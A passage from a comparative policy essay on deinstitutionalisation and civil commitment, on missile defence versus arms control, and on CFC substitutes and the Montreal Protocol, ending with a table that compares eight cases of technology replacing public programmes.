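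The number of patients in the hospitals fell faster than Kennedy had hoped, and was down 62% by 1975. Planners thought the country needed 1,500 centres, but by 1980 the federal government had funded just over 700. Many of these did little for the people leaving hospital. *The Paradox of Deinstitutionalization* (Grob, 1995) reports that staff preferred psychotherapy and better-off patients with milder problems, and that from 1968 Congress gave the centres new duties as its attention turned to drug and alcohol abuse. Gronfein found no relation between the centres' activity and the fall in hospital populations.

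A programme can therefore close because people believe a technology has replaced it, before the technology can actually do so. When New York dismantled its tuberculosis services, it at least had drugs that could cure the disease. Chlorpromazine was not a cure, and although it reduced hallucinations and delusions, it did much less for the apathy and withdrawal that stop many people with schizophrenia from holding a job or running a home. State hospitals had also provided food, shelter, nursing and someone to hand out the medicine, even if they did so badly.

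Harcourt notes that several scholars think the drugs did more to change opinion, by making severe mental illness look like a treatable disease, than to reduce the number of patients directly. Legislators who believed it was treatable could see discharge as progress and feel less need to check where patients would go and what care they would get. This belief contributed to the closures, but it would probably not have been enough by itself, since states acted on it slowly until federal payments made discharge profitable.

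Care outside hospital did work on a small scale. Charles Kiesler and Amy Sibulkin reviewed 14 experiments, most of them randomised, that compared it with hospital treatment, and concluded that the alternatives did better for a wide range of patients. In Wisconsin, teams of staff actively followed patients in the community and linked them to well-organised services, and other places copied the scheme. These patients also took drugs, but the drugs complemented a programme that still needed funding and staff.

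### Court rulings and Italy's reform

*Civil commitment* is the legal power to hold and treat a person who has not been convicted of a crime. California restricted it in 1967 to people who were dangerous or "gravely disabled", and other states followed. Florida had kept Kenneth Donaldson in hospital for nearly fifteen years. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may not merely confine someone who is not dangerous and can live safely outside, alone or with help.

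Rael Jean Isaac and Virginia Armat blamed public interest lawyers for the rapid discharges of the 1970s, in a book that The American Prospect (1991) reviewed sceptically. Stricter laws kept some people out of hospital, but the hospital population had already fallen 40% by 1970 and 65% by the end of the year Donaldson won. Courts may have had more effect when they ordered states to improve their hospitals, because discharging patients was cheaper than bringing wards up to standard.

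Italy's legislation went further than any American state's. A 1978 law ended new admissions to mental hospitals and moved care to community services and small units in general hospitals. No new drug prompted the law. The psychiatrist Franco Basaglia, who inspired it, saw mental hospitals as a means of repression that made patients worse. In Trieste, where he had directed the hospital, staff set up community centres while they emptied it, but other regions were slower to build services. Twelve years after the law, Mechanic and Rochefort found little good data on Italy, but there were signs that many patients had moved to institutions that were no longer called hospitals.

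### Homelessness and imprisonment

The consequences of discharging patients without services were plain by the end of the 1970s. *Abandonment of Responsibility for the Seriously Mentally Ill* quotes an assessment that listed huge numbers of patients returning to hospital, abuse in the new business of running community homes, and decay among people living in "welfare" hotels.

Mechanic and Rochefort judged deinstitutionalisation to be one of several causes of homelessness, though its contribution is hard to measure. In most of the American studies they collected, between a quarter and a half of homeless people had significant psychiatric symptoms, and 11% to 33% had been in a psychiatric hospital. These surveys do not show how many would have been long-term patients under the old system. The timing supports the view that there were other causes. Most of the discharges came before 1980, while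 benefits and housing programmes were growing. In the 1980s the federal government cut housing subsidies and took many mentally ill people off disability benefits, though courts later restored some of those benefits. The people who suffered most were often young adults who had never been long-stay patients.

Prisons are a closer match, at least in total numbers. Harcourt shows that the share of Americans behind bars is now about the same as the share who were in prisons or mental hospitals from the 1930s to the 1950s. Lain, in *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions*, argues that severely ill patients left the state hospitals and eventually ended up in secure beds in jails and prisons. But the hospitals had held many women and old people, while most prisoners are fairly young men, so the similar totals do not prove that the same kinds of people moved from one to the other.

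In *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill*, Raphael and Stoll (2013) looked for a shift from mental hospitals to prisons and jails within separate demographic groups. They found none between 1950 and 1980, when the hospitals lost most of their patients. They found one between 1980 and 2000, largest among white men, and estimated that it accounted for 4% to 7% of the growth in imprisonment. That is too little to make hospital closures a main cause of mass imprisonment. But the number of people in prisons and jails grew by more than a million in those twenty years, so even this share amounts to tens of thousands of people who would once have been in hospital.

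### The return of civil commitment

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), that called for "shifting homeless individuals into long-term institutional settings". It told the Attorney General to seek the reversal of court rulings that obstruct civil commitment and to help states adopt "maximally flexible" standards for it. It also told federal agencies to consider favouring states with stronger commitment rules when awarding grants. The order provided no new money for hospital beds. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, condemned it as an expansion of indefinite forced treatment.

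A year later, federal agencies had allowed states to commit more homeless people with mental illness or addiction, according to CBS News' *Trump policy clears way for civil commitment of homeless in some states* (2026). Knopf (2026) reports in *‘The story is always the same’* that North Carolina's leaders instead want fewer unnecessary commitments and more voluntary treatment.

California's experience suggests that broadening a law may change little by itself. In 2023 the state widened its definition of "gravely disabled" so that more people would qualify for *conservatorship*, in which a court lets someone else make decisions about a person's care. *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment* (Kendall and Wiener, 2026) found that the number of conservatorships had barely changed in most of the largest counties. In Santa Barbara County it had dropped by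 1%. Part of the reason may be that counties lacked the resources for a flood of new patients, as their officials had warned. In September 2026 the governor signed two modest bills to help the state's separate mental health court reach more people, while two more ambitious ones failed (CalMatters, *New laws make incremental tweaks to California’s mental health court*, 2026).

States are also still limited by Medicaid's exclusion, which generally bars federal payment for adults aged 21 to 64 in psychiatric institutions with more than 16 beds. By January 2025, fourteen states and the District of Columbia had waivers for short mental health stays, but stays under the order would be long. Between 2021 and 2024, members of Congress introduced at least four bills to repeal the exclusion, but none became law.

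## Missile defence as a replacement for arms control

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a technological fix for nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union each deterred attack by threatening to destroy the other in return. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), a televised speech, Reagan asked whether it would not be "better to save lives than to avenge them", and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Its scientists explored lasers, particle beams, rail guns and small rockets, many of them to be based in orbit, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight.

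Reagan presented SDI as a step towards arms control, not an alternative to it. He said that it would probably take decades, that the United States would keep its nuclear deterrent in the meantime, and that defences could "pave the way" for agreements to abolish the weapons. Some supporters went further. Reason's *Keeping the Peace* argued that an effective defence could achieve as much as a treaty against deploying a new class of missiles, by making those missiles useless. According to a document published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), the administration first described strategic defence as a possible substitute for deterrence, and later as a system that would let more missiles through and would complement deterrence.

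Weinberg had hoped that civil defence, such as fallout shelters, would stabilise the nuclear balance. A Pentagon study by Glenn Kent, an air force general, had already given reason to doubt this in the early 1960s. As Kent recounts in *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study examined shelters, warning systems, and defences against bombers and missiles, and concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of them with a larger attack that cost less than the defence.

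### How an attacker can respond

A government can plan ahead to defeat a technology, unlike the bacteria and mosquitoes that evolved resistance to drugs and insecticides. A missile defence takes a decade or more to build, and the other side can spend those years preparing to defeat it.

A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes. It then releases its warheads, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and re-enter the atmosphere about a minute before they explode. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes what an attacker could do at each stage.

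Decoys work best during a warhead's long coast through space. A light balloon follows the same path there as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. The attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them, so the defender has to shoot at all of them or guess.

Hitting a missile before it releases anything would avoid this problem, which is one attraction of putting weapons in orbit. But because satellites circle the Earth, only a few are over the right place at any moment. The physicists estimate that stopping a single liquid-fuelled North Korean missile would take at least 400 orbiting interceptors, even if they fired almost automatically. North Korea has since tested a solid-fuelled missile that burns for about 170 seconds instead of 289, and stopping one of those would take at least 1,600 interceptors.

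An attacker can also add warheads. American engineers developed missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets, and justified the early work as a way to get through a future Soviet defence. The United States was ahead in this technology, so it did not try to ban it in the arms talks that ended in 1972. The Soviet defence hardly existed, but the work it was used to justify helped to start an expensive round of the arms race, which Deborah Shapley described in an essay in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980). The Soviet Union deployed its own version in 1975, on missiles large enough to carry many warheads, and American officials began to fear for their missile silos. By 1980 they were planning a $40 billion scheme to keep a new missile safe by moving it around.

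The defence is also vulnerable to attack because it depends on a small number of large radars and satellites, and losing a few could blind it. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the main tracking radars could not follow objects behind it. An attacker could cause such an explosion deliberately, or a successful interception might set one off.

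### Nitze's test

The Reagan administration's own standard for a defence came from Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, sets out Nitze's three conditions. A defence had to be effective, it had to survive attack, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin":

cost of stopping one more missile < cost of one more missile

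If this holds, an opponent gains little by building more missiles, but if it does not, the defence encourages a build-up. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Soviet officials were already arguing that SDI would force them to add missiles instead of reducing them.

The Physical Society's prices show how far current defences are from passing the test. An extra missile costs about $20 million, judging by American production costs. The interceptors that now guard the United States cost about $70 million each, and the defender would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. Four interceptors cost $280 million, or 14 times as much as the missile. If the missile also releases nine convincing balloons, the defender needs 40 interceptors, which cost $2.8 billion, or 140 times as much as the missile. To pass, an interceptor would have to cost less than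 $5 million if the missile carried no balloons, and less than $500,000 if it carried nine.

Interceptors in orbit compare worse on cost. A system that could stop ten liquid-fuelled missiles and give its operators 30 seconds to decide whether to fire would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to set up, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile. That is 500 to 900 times the price of the missile. Launches have become much cheaper since the estimates behind these figures, but they made up only about 40% of the assumed cost, so even free launches would leave the defender paying hundreds of times more than the attacker.

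Costlow objects that nobody applies this test to other weapons. An aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, and a far cheaper weapon could sink it. He would compare the price of a defence with the value of the cities it protects, and he points out that an opponent may be unable or unwilling to spend more on missiles. This is a good argument for buying some defence against a poor country with few missiles, since the United States can afford to outspend North Korea many times over. The argument is much weaker against a rich opponent. Whether a defence can replace arms control depends on what the other side builds next, which Nitze's test is meant to predict. Nitze thought American technology could not yet pass the test.

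### What the research and the tests found

In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, whose members had seen classified research, published a detailed assessment of SDI's most ambitious weapons, lasers and particle beams. The group found that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. It thought that just learning whether such weapons could be effective and survive attack would take a decade or more of intensive work, and noted that this would give the other side plenty of time to respond. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* reports that a Soviet commission had also been sceptical and expected no prototypes before about 2000.

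By the end of the century the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media. It then took on the smaller task of defending itself against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. To do this, it withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had restricted American and Soviet missile defences. The present system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to destroy warheads by colliding with them.

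These interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the Physical Society's 2025 report. The hits showed that an interceptor can find and strike a warhead in space, a considerable achievement, but the tests were easier than a real attack would be. The testers timed every successful test so that the sun would light up the target. Any decoys they used were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and the interceptor's computer had this information in advance. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and no test involved several missiles at once.

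The Pentagon's testing office says the system can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, rejected an earlier version of the Physical Society's findings, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

Even a fairly reliable system leaves great danger when the weapons are nuclear. Suppose each interceptor has a 55% chance of success, as in the tests, and that the four interceptors aimed at each warhead succeed or fail independently. The chance of stopping one warhead is about 96%, but the chance of stopping all ten in an attack of ten is only 66%. These figures are probably too high, because a design fault or a good decoy would defeat all four interceptors together.

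### Did SDI give the United States leverage?

A defence that did not work might still have been useful in negotiations. According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the programme played some role in ending the Cold War. The usual argument is that Soviet leaders realised they could not match American technology and made concessions instead.

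There is some support for this. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, describes SDI as an important bargaining chip. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons if the United States would limit SDI. In December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles.

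But a bargaining chip is useful only to someone willing to give it up. At Reykjavik, Reagan refused to limit SDI, and Gorbachev withdrew his offer. The INF Treaty became possible after Gorbachev stopped insisting on those limits in early 1987. Soviet documents suggest that he changed his position for some reason other than Reagan's firmness, though supporters could argue that it had worn him down.

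Podvig's study of the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry, shows that Soviet officials hardly considered SDI in their military estimates until about 1985. By then they had already agreed to return to arms talks, and their negotiating positions had barely changed since 1983. In July 1985 the government approved a large programme of its own missile defences and space weapons, much of which the defence industry had already been developing. After Reykjavik the government turned to cheaper countermeasures, including faster-burning engines, anti-satellite weapons and missiles that would carry up to ten separate second stages to give the defence more targets. Once Soviet leaders were confident that such measures would work, they could stop worrying about SDI and negotiate.

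Arms control also restrained Soviet weapons in a way that SDI had not. By early 1987 officials had cancelled most of the experiments on a test craft for an orbiting laser weapon, apparently to protect the negotiations. (The craft then failed to reach orbit because of a software error.)

Podvig concludes that SDI obstructed arms control and put no measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy. Kataev's papers cannot rule out that fear of a new arms race made Gorbachev keener to negotiate, but they make it unlikely that SDI forced the main Soviet concessions. They are also better evidence than participants' contradictory memories.

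### What limited the arsenals

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and roughly 12,000 by 2025. Most of the reduction came before the United States installed its present defence in 2004, so missile defence cannot explain it. The end of the Cold War explains a large part of it. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel promises, without a treaty. Treaties limited longer-range weapons and let each side check that the other was complying.

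The early treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did less to cut arsenals than the later ones. Under the ABM Treaty, both countries gave up nationwide defences so that neither could strike first and expect to escape retaliation. Shapley points out that this was easy to accept in 1972, when such defences looked impractical. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, which continued to increase. Under the later INF Treaty, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the START treaty signed that year limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules.

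Neither government would have trusted the other to keep such promises without a way to check, and the Soviet Union long refused to admit inspectors. Reconnaissance satellites, which first returned pictures in 1960, let each country count the other's missile silos and submarines. They complemented arms control, because they could show how many silos a country had, but a treaty had to set the limit. The satellites also depended on the treaties, since the ABM Treaty banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding weapons from them.

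Satellites also influenced what the treaties could cover. They can count large missiles but not the warheads inside, which have to be inspected in person. The INF Treaty let inspectors watch a missile factory in each country for thirteen years. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and in some of them inspectors counted the warheads on a missile. But Shapley warned in 1980 that better satellites, with continuous, immediate coverage, would help armies fight as well as help governments verify treaties, and would give each side more reason to build anti-satellite weapons.

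Weinberg's hope that the hydrogen bomb would make large-scale war too frightening to start has held up so far, partly through luck. In September 1983, six months after Reagan's speech, a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty correctly judged the report a false alarm. Civil defence did little to make this peace more stable. Arms control probably did more, by reducing the number of weapons and giving each side better information about the other.

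### Golden Dome and the end of New START

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a much larger missile defence, which he later named Golden Dome. Previous administrations had mostly aimed to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Golden Dome is also meant to stop missiles from major powers, using interceptors on land, at sea and in space, with the aim of "forever ending" the missile threat (Moric, 2025, *Dome of Delusion*). In May 2025 Trump said that it would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term (Science News, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*).

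Moric writes that Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, had impressed Trump. Defence against ordinary explosives can tolerate failures that would be disastrous with nuclear weapons. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, the defenders stopped perhaps 60% to 80% of the ballistic missiles that had not failed on their own. About ten hit their targets and did little damage, but a single nuclear warhead among them could have destroyed a city.

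The Physical Society's report appeared in February 2025, before Trump had chosen a design, and covered only North Korea. Against ten of its solid-fuelled missiles, a defence in orbit would need about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 to allow 30 seconds for deciding whether to fire. Russia has hundreds of long-range missiles. According to the report, the existing ground-based system is also likely to remain unreliable against all but the simplest attacks for the next 15 years.

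The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that defences can still strengthen deterrence and diplomacy and give leaders more time in a crisis. That may be true of a limited system. But Russia has developed gliding warheads, a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile to get past American defences, and China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. American defences are probably only one of China's reasons, since more silos would also help its missiles survive a first strike.

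New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The United States can still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, but its inspectors no longer have the right to check how many warheads a missile carries.

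## Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before industry had full replacements for them. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. Replacements for the hardest uses arrived within several years, and legal production of CFCs has almost ended.

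### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are stable, do not burn and are barely toxic, which made them much safer than the refrigerants they replaced. But their stability also lets them survive for decades, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC, and a cycle begins:

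1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone)
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂ (a loose oxygen atom sets the chlorine free)

The chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, winter ice clouds convert far more chlorine into a destructive form, and ozone falls quickly when sunlight returns in spring. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

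### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) follows DuPont, the American company that had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, through the dispute that followed.

Companies first replaced CFCs in spray cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. The United States and a few other countries then banned most CFC sprays. The change cost little because a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant did the same job.

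Replacing the chemicals used in refrigeration was harder. By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several possible substitutes, but all were either too toxic or too expensive to compete. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry group to oppose them. The pressure for limits soon faded because scientists lowered their estimates of eventual ozone loss from over 10% to between 2% and 4%, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

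In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was severely depleted each spring, which nobody had predicted. CFC use was also growing again. DuPont's scientists modelled the effects in 1986 and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company publicly supported a worldwide limit, and a year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

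The evidence against CFCs became much stronger just after the negotiations ended. Research flights linked Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine, and in March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. But company officials thought alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

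### Did the substitutes or the treaty come first?

Writers disagree about whether cheap substitutes made the treaty possible or the prospect of a treaty made substitutes worth developing. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because of what each seemed likely to cost and achieve. He had earlier written that American manufacturers had already begun to move to safe alternatives. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the protocol was pushing industry in directions that had recently "been considered impossible".

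DuPont's own account, from September 1986, gives some support to both views. The company said that by 1980 it had found alternatives that were safe and suitable for some uses, and that one was already in large-scale production. But it said neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to redesign equipment or bring the others to market. With the right incentives, it thought it could supply alternatives in volume in about five years, the time it needed to test for toxicity, build factories and adapt equipment. DuPont had dropped its research, so it had an interest in blaming weak incentives, but its behaviour fits the explanation. It cut the research when regulation looked unlikely and returned to substitutes when regulation looked likely.

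DuPont also stood to gain. It made little profit on the two main CFCs, but it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. Hardly anyone would pay such prices while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Its customers could afford the change because CFCs were a small part of their costs. In a hypothetical example, a tenfold price rise would add $18 to the cost of a $500 refrigerator that contains $2 worth of CFC.

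An international treaty suited DuPont better than national rules. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the spray-can ban, while European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore credit a combination of DuPont's commercial interests, the threat of stricter American regulation and public alarm about the ozone hole.

In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) tested the two explanations by counting patents. She tracked 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Few patents mentioned them before 1987, and the number was not rising. She compared them with 28 industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. From 1988 to 1992, each candidate appeared in about 21 more patents a year than this comparison would predict, a rise of almost 400%. That figure is probably too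 high, because many patents name several of the chemicals and the method counts those patents more than once. When she treated all 14 as a single group and used a different comparison, the rise was about 135%.

Monthly patent filings for substitutes rose gradually after the agreement, and 87% of the firms that filed after 1987 had never patented anything on these chemicals before. This suggests that most companies had not already invented substitutes and kept them secret. If they had, they should have rushed to file in the months after the agreement, before a competitor did. DuPont and another producer, Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks, so they probably had a head start. Consumer pressure does not explain the rise either, since patents also increased sharply for substitutes with only industrial uses.

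The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the science. The evidence against CFCs grew stronger within six months of the agreement, and a comparison with unrelated chemicals cannot remove the effect of news about ozone. Without a treaty, that news would probably have led to strict national laws. The patents are therefore better evidence that expected regulation drove the research than that this particular treaty did.

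Before the Montreal Protocol, substitutes for CFCs existed only in a limited sense. Chemists had known for decades that replacing some of the chlorine in a CFC with hydrogen gives a *hydrochlorofluorocarbon* (HCFC), which does less damage to ozone, and that replacing all of it gives a *hydrofluorocarbon* (HFC), which does almost none. But they did not know how to make most of these compounds cheaply on a large scale, whether the compounds were safe, or how to adapt existing machines to use them. Governments and companies were willing to accept a modest treaty because they knew that replacements were feasible. The treaty made the remaining work worth paying for, and progress on that work made a complete ban acceptable a few years later.

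DuPont had not planned some of the best replacements. Electronics manufacturers, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for a new solvent.

### How the treaty worked

The original targets were modest, but governments tightened them twice in five years.

| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by 1999 |
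| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Poorer countries had until 2010. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, stresses that the cuts were permanent and that poorer countries eventually had to meet the same final targets. The limits also applied to consumption as well as production, with consumption defined as

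consumption = production + imports − exports

A country could not meet its target by closing its own factories and importing the same chemicals from somewhere else.

Expert panels kept the targets up to date. One panel reviewed the science of the ozone layer, and another, with many members from industry, advised on which replacements were practical. Governments could then speed up cuts in chemicals the protocol already controlled without negotiating a new treaty. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times.

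Poorer countries objected that richer ones used more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. In London in 1990, the richer countries agreed to pay the poorer countries' compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. The richer countries refused to make companies license the new technology, and this refusal protected DuPont and the other large producers.

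### Why countries joined

Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it helps to protect it, so each has a reason to let others do the work. To counter this, the protocol barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members.

The economist Scott Barrett analysed the effect as a tipping point. Here is a simplified version. Suppose a country has *N* possible trading partners, of which *k* have joined. Trade with each partner is worth *v*, and joining has a net cost *c*, after subtracting the benefit to the country of its own cuts. If it joins, it can trade with the *k* members. If it stays out, it can trade with the other *N* − *k* countries. It does better by joining if

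v × k − c > v × (N − k), so k > N/2 + c/(2v)

With 100 partners, *v* = 1 and *c* = 20, a country should stay out if fewer than 60 others have joined and join if more than 60 have. The two stable outcomes are that nobody joins or that everybody does. The Multilateral Fund also helps by lowering the net cost, *c*. If it covers all of *c*, the tipping point falls from 60 to 50.

A treaty like this needs a way to get past the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early members knew they would not be making sacrifices alone. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites a study by Ulrich Wagner in which early ratification by some countries led others to ratify.

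Threats of trade sanctions often lack credibility because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. But the protocol's members had their own reason to impose the trade ban, since it would stop CFC production from moving to non-members. According to Barrett, they never had to carry out the threat.

The trade ban was probably not decisive for every country. The United States expected the treaty's health benefits to far exceed its costs, so it had good reason to cut CFCs even without the ban. China and India, which had large populations and fast-growing demand for refrigerators, joined only in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had agreed to the fund. The threat of lost trade seems not to have been enough to persuade them without money. The protocol eventually became one of the few treaties that every country has ratified.

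### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Because scientists know roughly how quickly CFC-11 breaks down, the team could calculate from its concentration that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but leaks could not easily explain such a rise, so somebody was probably making it again.

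The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues compared the timing of CFC-11 peaks measured in South Korea and Japan with the winds. They traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

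A substitute can make a ban affordable and still leave people with a financial reason to break it. Foam makers had had substitutes for CFC-11 for decades, but several Chinese manufacturers told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

The Chinese government responded with inspections, prosecutions and closures of illegal plants. By 2019 worldwide emissions had fallen to about their level of 2008 to 2012, and emissions from eastern China had also dropped. The quick reversal probably prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Governments' production reports had not shown the problem, so independent air monitoring was as important here as satellites and inspectors were to nuclear treaties.

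### The recovery of the ozone layer

*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the protocol with ending 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than production fell because CFCs last so long. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The World Meteorological Organization, which co-sponsors the assessments, reports these dates in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of December 2026.

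The ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). One small hole is limited evidence of recovery, because its size also depends on the weather. The slow decline of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere since about 2000 is better evidence.

Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions of *feedstocks*, ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The protocol largely exempts feedstocks. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track long-term recovery. A smaller monitoring network would make another episode like that of CFC-11 harder to detect.

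The substitutes have also needed regulation. HCFCs still damage ozone somewhat, so governments are phasing them out too. HFCs do not damage ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the protocol to reduce their use. WMO expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

### Why cheap clean energy has not settled climate policy

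Solar and wind power are now cheap, but climate policy still faces obstacles that the Montreal Protocol largely avoided. A few companies made most CFCs and could profit from replacing them, whereas many coal and oil companies would lose their main business. CFCs were also a minor cost in a limited range of products, while fossil fuels supply energy to almost the whole economy. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* points out that clean energy must compete with existing coal plants, which their owners have already paid to build. A new solar farm may be cheaper than a new coal plant but not cheap enough to close an old one. Trade limits are also harder to design. A customs officer can find out whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but, as Barrett notes, two identical products from the same country can have very different carbon footprints. Cheaper clean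 energy makes emissions limits less costly and so easier to adopt, but governments still have to agree on and enforce them.

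## What separates the successes from the failures

Cheap substitutes made the Montreal Protocol stricter instead of unnecessary. Most of the other programmes shrank or closed after a technology arrived, though rarely because of the technology alone. The table compares all eight cases on the same four questions. Smallpox and malaria have separate rows because the two campaigns ended differently.

| Technology and programme | Did the programme end? | Did the technology cause the ending? | What public machinery did it need? | Did the problem or the compulsion return? |
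|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin and detention for venereal disease | Yes, over about thirty years, though legal powers remain | Partly; peace, law and changing attitudes did much of the rest | Testing, clinics, partner tracing | Syphilis did; mass detention did not |
| Combined drugs and tuberculosis sanatoriums | Yes, within about twenty years | Mostly | Months of supervised treatment | Both did, in New York |
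| Vaccine and routine smallpox vaccination | Yes, everywhere | Yes, after eradication | A worldwide search for cases | Neither |
| DDT and malaria control | Spraying ended in many places, often too early | Partly; early success made spraying look unnecessary, and donors left | Surveillance, laboratories, steady funding | Malaria did |
| Vaccines and Covid-19 lockdowns | Yes, nearly everywhere by 2022 | Largely, though some lockdowns ended without them | Mass vaccination | The virus stayed; passes and mandates followed |
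| Contraceptives and coercive population control | India's worst campaign ended in 1977; China relaxed its limits from 2016 | No; Indian voters and China's shrinking workforce did | Trained staff, follow-up care | Pressure on Indian women continued |
| Antipsychotics and mental hospitals | Mostly; patient numbers fell by 90% | Partly; federal money explains the timing better | Housing and community care, often missing | Many patients moved to nursing homes, some to jails |
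| Missile defence and arms control | The last American–Russian limits on long-range weapons lapsed in 2026 | No | Radars, satellites, interceptors | The danger never went away |
| CFC substitutes and the Montreal Protocol | No | There was no ending to explain | The treaty, which created the market | Illegal production did, until China closed the plants |

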